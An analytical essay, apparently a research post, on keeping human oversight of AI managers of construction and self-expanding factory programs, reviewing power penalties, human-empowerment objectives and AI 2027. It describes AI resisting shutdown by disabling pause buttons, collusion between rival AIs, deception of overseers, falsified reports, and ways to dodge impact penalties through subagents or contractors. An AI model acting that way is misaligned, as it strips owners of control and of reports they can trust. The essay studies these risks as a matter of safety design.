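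Before construction starts, the owner could test the payment checker by simulating six months of purchasing. The owner would instruct the purchasing system to inflate some prices and ask the payment checker not to report them, then count how often the checker reported the request. A high rate would be encouraging, although a model that recognized the test might behave better than it would on a real project.

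### Pressure to drop the approvals

A rival company that let AI make all 10 slow decisions would open its data center 20 days earlier and save $4 million. Drexler expects competition to push people to hand decisions to AI when seconds matter, as in missile defense and high-speed trading. He thinks this is much less likely for strategic decisions, because an AI that could make an excellent decision could also suggest excellent options for people to choose from.

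People can also approve a response in advance. Before work starts, the directors might agree that if the generator manufacturer falls more than three weeks behind, the AI may switch to the second supplier for up to $400,000 extra. Handling half of the 10 decisions this way would cut the cost of human control to $2 million. Drexler's example is American nuclear strategy, which officials have revised over decades although it allows for a very fast response. This is evidence that slow planning and quick action can coexist, but it is weaker evidence about companies, which face commercial pressure that nuclear planners do not.

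He also suggests that a decision maker under time pressure could scan a list of good options and "make a quick, gut choice". This would make the problem worse, because a director who did that for all 40 packages would be approving them as a matter of routine.

Drexler also predicts that senior people will want to keep their authority. He offers no data for this, but it seems plausible for construction, where lenders and permit offices would insist on some human signatures even if the directors did not. Most owners could probably accept a 1% cost on one building, but a builder that avoided it on every project might gradually outgrow its competitors.

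The AI critics may be more vulnerable to cost-cutting than the directors. A commenter on Drexler's post guessed that consulting many systems instead of one would take 10 to 20 times as much computing hardware. If computing for a single system cost $200,000 over the project, 20 times that would be $4 million, as much as the delays from human decisions would cost. A finance director could remove most of the critics without anybody outside the company noticing.

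### Separate parts with one aim

The systems might also push a project in one direction without secretly cooperating. Drexler answers that a group of agents, even perfectly rational ones, need not pursue a common goal, and that an owner can consult one system or its competitor, which is impossible with a single agent. The first point is correct and standard in game theory, but it shows only that a group need not act as one agent. Drexler concedes that harmful agent-like behavior could emerge by accident and calls this "a real concern".

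A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* argued that systems with many parts, such as corporations and ant colonies, can have goals that are very hard to change, and that a whole system can gradually become harmful even if every part behaves well. These examples are real groups, but neither is made up of AI systems.

The data center project could drift like this if every system's score depended on the opening date. Suppose demand for computing falls in month 14, and the directors wonder whether to stop. The purchasing system has ordered early because late deliveries lower its score, and the scheduler has arranged the crews around those orders. The critics look for anything that could delay the opening, so they oppose a pause as the largest delay of all. Every system would advise the directors to continue, although none had lied or hidden anything. The company could avoid this by assigning one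 critic to make the best case for stopping or for a smaller building, and by scoring that critic without regard to the opening date.

Drexler often compares an open agency to a human organization. In the *Framework* he notes that people have built spacecraft that reached the Moon although no single person understood the whole project. But human organizations also depend on people who object. *Liberty by Design Up to Speed Version*, an essay on AI and political power, points out that institutions often avoid illegal acts because employees might refuse to carry them out or might alert the public, and that full automation would remove this restraint. In reply to a related worry, Drexler says that AI systems can be steadier than people, who have personal ambitions. That may be true, but a system without such ambitions may also never refuse an improper instruction.

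Many people in this example could still refuse, including the engineers, accounts staff and crews. The loss of human checks would be greatest in routine reporting. An AI that files concrete test results might not mention that two of them look copied, as a junior employee might today.

The company could let every AI system send warnings directly to a named director, but this would only work if the director kept reading them. If 2% of the 3,000 small orders set off a false alarm, the director would get 60 over the project, or a little more than one every two weeks. At 20%, the director would get about six a week and might soon start to ignore them.

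## A factory builder penalized for gaining power

Spending limits like those on the data center's purchasing system restrict what an AI can do, whatever its goal. A power penalty changes the score the AI works toward, so it has less reason to look for ways around the limits. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner developed one such method, attainable utility preservation. The agent earns reward for its task, minus a penalty for changing its attainable utility, which is how well it could do at a goal if it tried its best.

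One of Turner's drawings shows what this should mean for a robot that makes paperclips. He crossed out "Build lots of factories", along with the options of the robot copying itself or doing nothing. The robot should instead find modest ways to make paperclips more efficiently. Turner stressed that the drawing illustrated the concept and not any particular formula, but the choice of formula matters a great deal for an AI whose task is to build a factory.

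### Ability at other goals

An early formula comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. The designer gives the agent a task and a set of other goals, which can be random. At each step, the agent's score is the task reward *R* minus this penalty:

penalty = *L* × Σ|*Qᵢ*(act) − *Qᵢ*(wait)| ÷ Σ*Qᵢ*(wait)

*Qᵢ*(act) is the total reward the agent could expect on another goal, *i*, if it took the action now and then did its best at that goal. *Qᵢ*(wait) is the same quantity if it did nothing for one step first. The vertical bars mean that gains and losses both count, and Σ adds up the changes for all the other goals. Dividing by the total for waiting turns the change into a proportion. The designer chooses *L*, the penalty weight.

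The designer doesn't need to list everything the agent shouldn't break. If a robot in a factory spills paint, it becomes worse at every goal that needs a clean floor. If it breaks an expensive machine, it becomes worse at making many kinds of products.

Turner and colleagues tested the idea in five tiny grid worlds. A standard learning agent pushed a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. The penalized agent, which looked nine steps ahead, avoided these side effects and also completed the other two tests. A simpler version that compared acting and waiting over only one step still disabled the off-switch, because the shutdown came after that step.

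In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested the penalty in larger game worlds with randomly generated layouts. Basing the penalty on a single random goal was enough for the agent to finish its tasks and avoid many side effects. The two studies are good evidence that the penalty can prevent clumsy damage in games. On a real project, somebody would have to estimate how well an AI with contracts, passwords and a crane schedule could achieve goals nobody has given it, which is much harder.

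### Ability at the agent's own goal

Turner later worried about a loophole. An agent usually wants power to achieve its own goal, so a clever one might become far better at that goal while its measured ability at the other goals stayed the same. For example, it could build a machine that held it back whenever it worked on one of those.

In 2020 he therefore proposed measuring the agent's ability at its own task. After several adjustments he arrived at a formula he numbered equation 5:

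penalty = *L* × max(*V*(after acting) − *V*(after waiting), 0) ÷ (*V*(now) − *Q*(wait))

*V* is the most reward the agent could expect to collect on its task from a given situation onward, with later rewards counting for less and the penalty left out. *V*(now) applies to the present situation, and the other two apply to the situations one step later. *Q*(wait) is the most the agent could expect if it waited one step and then did its best. The bottom of the fraction is therefore how much expected reward the agent would lose by waiting one step. The "max" means only gains count. The top line leaves out reward collected in the current step, so the agent is penalized only for improving its prospects.

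Turner has since added a warning that his 2020 text treats reward as the agent's goal, which he now considers a misconception. In his later view, reward during training reinforces the thinking that led to it, and the finished system may not pursue reward at all. He had already said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that maximizing an objective seemed the wrong way to describe the AI people want. Equation 5 therefore describes an agent that plans by calculating this score. A system trained on the score might behave differently. For instance, it might learn to tend to avoid preparing for anything.

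### The cost of an 11-step factory

In this invented example, a factory takes *n* steps to build, and the task gives a reward of 1 on the last step and nothing before. Waiting changes nothing on the site. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by *g* = 0.99.

With *k* steps left, the reward is *k* − 1 steps away, so *V*(now) = *g*ᵏ⁻¹. If the agent builds, its prospects rise to *g*ᵏ⁻². If it waits, they stay at *g*ᵏ⁻¹. The top line of equation 5 is the difference, *g*ᵏ⁻²(1 − *g*). Waiting a step turns a prospect of *g*ᵏ⁻¹ into one of *g*ᵏ, so the bottom line is *g*ᵏ⁻¹(1 − *g*). The fraction is therefore 1/*g*, however many steps are left.

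Each step before the last therefore costs *L*/*g*. The last step costs nothing because it uses up the opportunity, and *V* falls.

The score for the whole project is the discounted reward minus the discounted penalties:

*g*ⁿ⁻¹ − (*L*/*g*)(1 + *g* + … + *g*ⁿ⁻²)

The sum in the second bracket equals (1 − *g*ⁿ⁻¹)/(1 − *g*). An agent that never builds scores zero, so building is worthwhile only if

*L* < *g*ⁿ(1 − *g*) ÷ (1 − *g*ⁿ⁻¹)

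| Steps to build the factory | Building is worthwhile only if *L* is below about |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 |
| 11 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 0.0058 |

The limit is low even without heavy discounting. As *g* approaches 1, it approaches 1/(*n* − 1), which is only 0.1 for 11 steps and about 0.01 for 100.

A designer could choose a very small *L*, but the penalty would then restrain little else. When Turner tried equation 5 on the off-switch grid world, where the task also had a reward of 1, the agent disabled its off-switch if *L* was 0.125 or less. An *L* low enough to permit the 11-step factory would also have let that agent resist shutdown. The two problems differ in other ways, so the comparison only points to a possible risk.

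Turner suggested starting with a large *L* and lowering it until the agent did something useful. He considered this safe if the formula penalized catastrophic plans perhaps ten times as heavily as the most ambitious reasonable plan. The factory example can't meet that condition, because the penalty for the 100-step factory is already 64*L* and the penalty for even an endless plan is at most about 101*L*. That limit holds because the penalty for one step can't exceed *L*/*g* as long as waiting earns no reward and no reward is negative.

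The formula has no term for ownership, either. The penalty for each step is *L*/*g* whether a company run by people holds title to the factory or the AI controls it through a company of its own. The AI would incur no penalty for acquiring title to ten spare acres if the land didn't bring the reward closer. Equation 5 penalizes the AI manager for making progress on the task, which is what the owner hired it to do.

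### What the AI could redirect

The version based on other goals gives a more sensible answer, because a factory increases the AI's ability to achieve those goals only if the AI could use it for them. Suppose the designer picks ten other goals, such as storing grain or making furniture, and an AI that waits could score 0.1 on each, for a total of 1.

If the AI keeps control of the finished factory, it might reach 0.3 on six of the goals. The total change is 1.2, so the penalty is 1.2*L*. With *L* = 1 this exceeds the reward of 1, and the AI doesn't build. If instead the AI's access ends at handover, and until then it could divert only a few deliveries, it might reach 0.12 on the same six goals. The penalty is then 0.12*L*, and the AI builds the same factory. These figures ignore discounting and the way the penalty spreads over the steps.

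The AI's access must actually end. The *Q* values measure the best the AI could do, including by breaking rules, so an AI that could copy the control-room passwords before handover would keep its 0.3. A contract clause would lower the penalty only if it changed what the AI was able to do. The measure therefore tracks effective control, as it should, but whoever calculates it has to know about the passwords.

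The 2019 formula also penalizes lost ability, which could make an AI reluctant to hand over the building. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent lost all its other abilities, and an agent with *L* above 1 never finished. Penalizing only gains in ability would fix this. An AI that resisted shutdown would still be penalized, because it could do more than if it had waited and been switched off.

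If the owner has already limited what the AI can redirect, the penalty does little harm to the project but also adds little protection. It would mainly serve as a second safeguard, reducing the AI's incentive to gain access that the owner forgot to block.

### Delayed rewards and progress payments

One reader asked Turner how an agent under equation 5 could do anything that takes several steps. An AI that makes paperclips has to move its arm toward the wire before it gets any reward, and the formula penalizes that movement. Turner replied that an agent that plans ahead can accept unrewarded steps for a later reward. The factory calculation supports this as long as *L* is small enough. But he agreed that penalizing an agent for approaching its objective was "weird", and he came to think it was worse than penalizing average gains across many goals.

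The designer could also reward each useful step, giving 0.01 for each of the factory's 100 steps instead of 1 at the end. Every step then uses up part of the remaining reward, so the agent's prospects never rise above what they would be if it waited. The penalty is therefore zero for any *L*, even though the factory is the same and the AI has the same control over it.

The reader worried that such payments require a supervisor to know in advance which steps are useful, so the AI would do only what a person would have thought of. This is less serious in construction, where owners and lenders already pay by progress. Paying an AI this way would still discourage it from trying building methods that aren't in the schedule.

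### Power for the owner, and pressure from rivals

Another critic thought the penalty would forbid an AI from inventing a better solar cell that made its owner richer at other people's expense. Turner answered that the ideal version doesn't directly penalize power gained for the user, though indirect effects might depend on the details. He also pointed out that the penalty is a trade-off, not a ban, so an agent may gain some power if the task is worth it.

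The penalty doesn't stop the owner from becoming richer, which suits a construction company because a penalty that did would rule out most factories. It also doesn't stop an owner from using obedient AI managers to dominate an industry, so competition authorities, lenders and permit offices would have to deal with that.

Turner thought an agent with the ideal penalty would be uncompetitive at many jobs but might be competitive at limited ones, such as construction tasks. By 2021 he was less hopeful about using the method on very capable AI. He compared the permitted impact to a knob and told AXRP that competing firms would each be tempted to turn it up a little. A builder that set *L* at 0.09 could take on the 11-step factory but not the 100-step one, and would lose the larger job to a rival that set *L* lower. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*,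 says it offers no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking.

### Subagents and contractors

The hardest objection to resolve is that an agent could create a second AI, or subagent, to pursue its goal. The penalty measures what the first agent can do, so the subagent might become very powerful without increasing the penalty.

In a simple form of this trick, the subagent holds the first agent back to keep its measured ability low. Turner answered that this also makes the first agent worse at its own goal, because equation 5 measures ability at that goal. In a subtler form, the agent designs the subagent so that pausing the work for a step leaves the agent's prospects just as good as continuing. Because the formula compares acting with waiting, the measured gain is then zero at every step, and the finished subagent can keep later penalties at zero too. Turner accepted that this was a real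 problem. He had fixed earlier flaws by changing the design and hoped to fix this one, but he didn't offer a formula that did.

A hired contractor can have a similar effect on the penalty. Suppose the AI spends one step signing a contract, and the contractor then completes the other 99 steps without further instructions. The AI's best action after signing is to wait, so it incurs no more penalties, and the total penalty for the factory is a single *L*/*g*. Building is then worthwhile whenever *L* is below *g*¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which is 63 times the limit for an AI that directs each step itself.

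Equation 5 would therefore encourage an AI manager to sign one large contract early and leave the contractor alone. That might reduce the AI's control of the site, but it would also commit the owner to most of the cost at once.

The differences between an ordinary contractor and a subagent matter more than the arithmetic. An ordinary contractor works for its own profit, and the AI didn't design it. If the owner signed the contract, the owner can suspend or end it, and the contractor's staff can refuse an unlawful instruction. A contractor is much more like a subagent if it is a shell company that follows the AI's decisions, or if it runs its crews with another copy of the same AI. An owner can check for this by finding out who can give the contractor orders and whether the contractor would still answer the owner's calls if the AI told it not to.

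### Protecting people's power instead

Turner's penalties measure the AI's abilities. The host of AXRP suggested that people mind a broken vase because it limits what they can do, rather than what the robot can do. Turner replied that a robot's possible actions are easier to specify than a person's.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to measure human power directly. Their AI estimates the probability that a person could reach each of many possible goals, without trying to guess which ones the person wants. It then squares each probability, adds up the squares and takes the logarithm to base 2. The result is in bits, where one bit equals a free choice between two outcomes the person is certain to be able to reach.

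Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes a person can reliably bring about. Someone choosing between two certain outcomes scores 1² + 1² = 2, or one bit. Someone choosing between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes at 50% each, scores 4 × 0.5² = 1, or zero bits. An owner who can finish a factory, sell it, pause the work or convert the building to a warehouse, each with certainty, has two bits. If an AI manager commits so much money to special equipment that the owner can only finish the factory, the owner drops to zero bits.

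The AI then combines everyone's power in a way that favors those who have least. With the 2025 settings, no gain for a person who already has at least one bit can make up for taking away someone else's last choice between two options. If a factory site would close a neighbor's only road, this rule would protect the neighbor, even if the owner gained a great deal.

In a small grid world, a robot with this objective fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved aside so that a simulated person could pass. It did so in all five training runs without knowing where the person wanted to go. The result is encouraging, but the test was tiny, with one person, one door and no conflict of interest.

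Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised objective from explicit principles. They prove that in simple models the AI would make binding commitments, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. It would also ask for confirmation of orders. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and discounts the future by a factor of 0.99 per step, the AI does best to ask once and then obey. One confirmation seems about right for an order to demolish a wall.

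An AI with this objective wouldn't avoid building a factory, since a factory can add to the owner's options. But it might prefer the wrong design. A plain warehouse suits more purposes than a data center with heavy cooling and switchgear, so an AI that knew nothing of the owner's plans could favor the warehouse until the owner ordered otherwise. Heitzig and Potham suggest giving more weight to goals the person is likely to have, though the AI would then have to learn what those goals are.

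The larger problem is that the AI may resist dismissal. In their 2026 model, it usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. If the AI thinks they depend on it heavily, it may also disable the pause button. An owner could hardly accept this from a construction manager. The 2019 penalty is better on this point because it gives the agent a reason to accept shutdown.

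The objective also doesn't directly limit the AI's own power. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a robot that shares its research findings, some of which only it can understand. Similarly, an AI manager might share its entire schedule with an owner who can't make sense of it. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether the AI gaining power is a problem if people gain power too. It would be a problem for an owner who later wants to replace the AI.

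### When more power would be tempting

Designers need penalties like these only if AI systems would otherwise tend to seek power. Turner's thesis proves that, in many environments, the best plan for most reward functions keeps options open and avoids shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that this kind of theorem doesn't support the conclusions about catastrophe that some writers draw from it.

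Tarsney (2025) makes fewer assumptions in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He considers an agent that reliably picks the best option for its goals, which are random and favor no outcome in advance. He defines power as the ability to influence how likely different outcomes are. He gives four precise versions of this definition, and the prediction depends on which one applies.

| Why option A gives more power than option B | Does a random agent choose A? |
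|---|---|
| A allows everything B allows, and something more | More often than B, but not always |
| A widens what B allows in every direction | Almost certainly |
| A allows everything B allows, and more, once some outcomes swap names | At least as often as B, and possibly no more often |
| A widens what B allows in every direction, once some outcomes swap names | More often than B, but not always |

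Swapping names means that the ability to choose between two electricians counts for as much as the ability to choose between two roofers.

Many real choices don't fit any row. Tarsney proves that no ranking of every possible choice by power can predict what random agents will prefer. For example, suppose four firms bid for a contract and the winner is drawn by lot. An AI could have the right to exclude one firm, which gives each of the others a one-third chance, or the right to favor one, which gives that firm a one-half chance and each of the others one-sixth. Neither right is simply more powerful, because which one is better depends on the firms. If three firms are fine and one is terrible, excluding the terrible one guarantees a good result, while favoring a good one leaves a one-sixth risk of getting the terrible one. If only one firm is any good, favoring it gives a one-half chance of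 success, while excluding another gives one-third.

An AI manager faces many choices of this kind. Authority to sign larger orders may come with tighter audits, and a longer contract may rule out other work. Tarsney concludes that in a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other opportunities, the general argument is of relatively little use for predicting what an agent will do. An agent's particular goals could still give it reason to seek power, as a purchasing system scored on prompt delivery would have reason to seek a larger budget.

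The prediction is much stronger for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. With almost any goal, such an agent would have reason to take that power, unless doing so meant giving up a great deal or the alternative was already excellent. A manager that needs a lender, a permit office and forty contractors to agree is far from having such power, though a system that could keep building factories without their agreement would be closer.

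More power for an AI doesn't always mean less for people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so willing to defer that any one of them could choose the toppings. An owner and an AI manager could likewise both have power over where to park the crane, as long as each would accept the other's choice. If they want different spots, one gets its way only if the other can't prevent it. Turner's penalties would apply to the AI's added ability in both cases, but a measure of human power would fall only when the owner could no longer get the crane moved.

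## Factories that build more factories

A construction project ends at handover, when the owner cuts off the AI manager's access to the site, keeps any money left in the budget and returns the rented machines. But a company could use its finished factory to make robots, steel frames and machine tools for a second factory, then use both to build two more. Even if every project in such a program followed the rules that limited the AI on the data center, the program could outgrow its directors' ability to supervise it.

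### Where a program differs from a project

A program that uses its factories' output to build more factories has no completion date. When a single building opens, the owner, the lender and an inspector all have to review it, and the AI manager's work ends. In a program of this kind, the AI manager runs each finished factory while building the next, so there is no natural point at which someone has to decide whether to continue.

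The program also produces its own budget. In the data center project, the AI could only spend the $400 million that people had budgeted before work began. The manager of a robot factory can either sell the robots and pay the owners or keep the robots and build with them, and whoever makes that choice determines how large the program becomes.

The machines also have to be more versatile than the rollers used on a dam. A group of machines that can build a complete factory could build power plants, vehicles or weapons.

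### How fast robots could multiply

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate how fast such growth could be. They wrote it for Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, and call it a rough research note.

In the first stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI directs human workers. The workers carry phones with cameras and microphones, and the AI uses the recordings to advise each person in real time and to coordinate whole projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double the average worker's output and triple it again by improving how firms are run. Output would double once more as office workers replaced by AI take manual jobs. Multiplied together, these gains come to 12, which they round to about 10.

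That figure is probably too high for the early years. Well-run firms are productive partly because they have good workers, so the first two gains may overlap. Twice as many workers would also need more cranes, tools and buildings to produce twice as much. Whatever its size, this gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

Self-reinforcing growth starts in the second stage, when robots can do all the physical work of making more robots. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, rather than any single robot copying itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways.

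One estimate of how fast factories could build more factories compares what they produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note prints both figures in billions, which doesn't affect the ratio.) If all of that output were new factories and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to cut this to a year or less.

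The second estimate starts with a $100,000 humanoid robot that works day and night, twice as well as the average laborer. It does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. New factories are slow and expensive to build, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human office work lowers it to about one year.

Both calculations are rough, and the appendix concludes with "a few years". The first also treats all manufacturing as interchangeable, although much of that $2.6 trillion is food, medicine and fuel, and a cannery can't switch to making machine tools. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

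Davidson and Hadshar then expect growth to accelerate, because manufacturing usually gets cheaper with experience. They think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, starting at one doubling a year, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in a little over five years.

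The proposed upper limit on how fast such factories could multiply is a doubling time of days or weeks, based on fruit flies and rats. Rats have brains and can double their numbers in six weeks, but that is poor evidence of how fast a network of mines, steel mills and chip plants could double.

### The zones in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025. In its account of mid-2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones for new factories, where "AI acts as central planner and red tape is waived."

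People still own the zones' factories. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and displaced workers arrive for high salaries and equity. In one of the two endings, the fictional AI company OpenBrain trades a fraction of a percent of its shares for car factories and converts them to make robots.

In the other ending, an AI called Agent-5 uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct people "in every detail of factory construction." This is Forethought's first stage, and it leaves trade contractors no control over means and methods. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month, and their economy doubles in less than a year.

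The description of the zones doesn't specify which permits the governments waive, but they presumably include zoning, environmental review and grid connection, which are among the slowest approvals for a large American project. Agent-5 still formally needs permission for major decisions, but officials almost always accept its recommendations. Early investors become trillionaires. In 2030, Agent-5's successor gets permission to build in areas where people live, and a few months later it kills almost everyone.

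In the ending with OpenBrain's car factories, the zones are much the same, but the American AI is loyal to the people in charge. Both outcomes are invented, so the scenario illustrates how ownership and control could separate but is not evidence that they will.

Some of the engineering case for factories that build more factories rests on rough comparisons. For example, Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs less than a million tons itself. But other companies supply the steel and many of the parts, and a ton of cars is much easier to make than a ton of the presses and robots that build them.

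The forecasters have revised their dates several times. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75% (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

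These revisions concern AI research, so they bring the zones closer only to the extent that inadequate software is delaying them. Somebody would still have to pass the laws, assemble the land and build the first factories.

### Ten years of doubling

Suppose a company reinvests everything, and its capacity doubles every two years. After ten years, its capacity has doubled five times, to 32 times the original. If human approvals stretch each doubling to two and a half years, capacity doubles only four times in the same period, to 16 times the original. The table shows two other cases, on the assumption that halving the reinvested share doubles the time each doubling takes.

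| Program | Growth in 10 years | Growth in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Everything reinvested, no waiting for approvals | 32-fold | 1,024-fold |
| Approvals add 20 days to each doubling | 29-fold | 851-fold |
| Approvals add six months to each doubling | 16-fold | 256-fold |
| Half the output reinvested, no waiting for approvals | 5.7-fold | 32-fold |

On the data center, ten slow decisions added 20 days and cost 1% of the budget. The same 20-day delay in every doubling would leave this program 9% smaller after ten years and 17% smaller after twenty. If two companies start at the same size and only one waits six months for approvals in every doubling, the company that doesn't wait would have two-thirds of their combined capacity after ten years and 80% after twenty.

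Permit delays also matter more as engineers improve the machines each year, because city councils still take about as long to read an application. If capacity could double every year, adding six months to each doubling would cut ten-year growth from 1,024-fold to about 100-fold.

A company could also weaken its human checks without canceling any, by adding factories faster than it adds supervisors. If ten people are enough to supervise the first factory, a program 32 times as large needs 320. A company that kept the original ten would have the same rules but about a thirtieth of the supervision per factory.

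The pressure to drop approvals depends on what the owner wants. Growing 16-fold in ten years is a return of 32% a year, which would satisfy almost any investor. The owner in the table's last row takes half of everything the factories make, which slows growth far more than approvals would, and may be happy with that. Relative size matters much more to companies fighting over a market and to governments preparing for war. In *AI 2027*, the two countries create the zones to speed up a military buildup.

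### When owners depend on the manager

An owner who holds title can normally dismiss the manager and keep the building. After ten years of this program, the directors could still dismiss the AI and keep the factories, but they might not be able to use them.

The directors would need to understand 32 times as many factories as they started with. The AI would have designed most of them, and the directors would know those through its reports. They would also need people to run the factories, and few people would have trained for work that machines had done for years. They would have to defend the factories against hackers, lawsuits and hostile competitors. In *AI 2027*, the AI that OpenBrain's researchers come to distrust also runs the company's cybersecurity. A building site that loses its AI can stop work until people have inspected it, but a program that supplied a country's electricity or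 medicines could not stop for long.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry from one company to a whole society, and its argument does not require any AI to plot against anyone. It starts from the claim that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and their spending drives most of what companies produce. Strikes, boycotts and votes have force because the people behind them are hard to replace.

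If AI does the work, human workers are no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage in which people remain rich, because they own capital or receive government payments, while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't. Firms and individuals also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes the change harder to reverse.

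An owner in this position might turn to the courts, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the courts' protection to weaken too. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies earning those profits can spend them on changing the law. In the worst case, AI-run industry outbids people for land, energy and raw materials, and people could struggle to afford necessities even as the economy grew quickly.

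A deed may not be enough to secure ownership, since ownership has always depended on other people to enforce it. Obedient AI wouldn't solve the problem, because an AI manager that carries out its owner's order to grow as fast as possible adds to the pressure on every other owner.

The argument is weaker on whether the process would be completed. Millions of people own shares through pension funds and receive dividends despite knowing almost nothing about the companies. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those companies employ people who need wages and can refuse orders or testify in court, but that answer works only if AI replaces nearly everyone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while robots still needed human repair crews, those crews would have a great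 deal of bargaining power.

### Limits on materials, power and land

A program can't double its output faster than its slowest supplier can. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines the bottlenecks and finds that a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China when funding is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears between a robot's motors and its joints. Existing suppliers make enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year.

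These limits are probably temporary. Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could make five to ten million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. That would be at least 300 times the 2025 figure of 16,000, although growth from such a small base is easier. They assume that human managers run the expansion, and mostly leave out robots that build robots.

Davidson and Hadshar expect energy, not raw materials, to set the final limit. They note that material shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or mined more. But that record comes from economies growing a few percent a year, when mining companies had decades to open new deposits, so it is much less informative about an industry that doubles every year.

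Economists tend to expect far slower growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. But a single program could double every two years without contradicting them. If it started at 0.01% of the economy, it would reach only about 0.3% after ten years, which is too small to show up in national growth figures but large enough to overwhelm its owners' supervision.

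In Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), the researcher Damon Binder estimates that a self-replicating economy could double about once a year even under heavy regulation. Someone who reposted the interview on a forum thought Binder's work showed that such growth was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was. That seems a fair criticism of Davidson and Hadshar's note too.

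Permits and land are a different kind of limit because governments can remove them. A permit office can hold back a program for as long as the law requires the office's approval. The zones in *AI 2027* grow quickly partly because two governments gave up that power.

### Capping each round, and using rivals as a check

Owners could also decide on each round of investment separately. A company that doubles every two years has only five rounds in ten years. If the directors halted all work for a month before each round, the company would still grow 28-fold in that time, instead of 32-fold. They could lose even less time by reviewing the next round while the current factories are under construction. The decisions get harder, though, because the fifth round involves 16 times as much construction as the first.

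A spending limit may not be enough to enforce such a cap. Contractors stop work when they aren't paid, but robots the program built don't need wages. The directors would have to control something the program can't make, such as land, grid connections, computer chips or reducers. An outside supplier of reducers could then stop the expansion even if the AI had falsified every report to the directors.

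A company that capped its own growth would fall behind rivals that didn't, so the cap would have to cover them too. *AI 2040*, which AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation and not a prediction, has the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. A reader's comment on the group's announcement of *AI 2040* quotes a footnote in which governments negotiate "severe limits" on robot production, but the world economy still grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months. Even a strict international cap could therefore leave people less time per doubling than the company in the table had.

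An owner who doubted one AI manager could ask several rival managers to examine its plans. This would be possible in *AI 2040*, where dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and all AI research becomes public. But the same rivalry pushes owners to drop approvals, and the rival AIs may also cooperate with each other. In both endings of *AI 2027*, the Chinese AI secretly offers the American one a deal. In one ending the American AI, Agent-5, accepts and deceives everyone, and in the other a loyal AI reports the whole conversation to the White House.

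An owner could hire a competitor's AI only as an auditor, which would provide some of the benefit of rivalry with less of the pressure. The auditor could compare the program's records with electricity bills, satellite images and deliveries from outside suppliers, but would have no control over the machines. If it reported that the factories had used enough steel for 40,000 robots but the manager had declared only 30,000, the directors could send an inspector to those factories.
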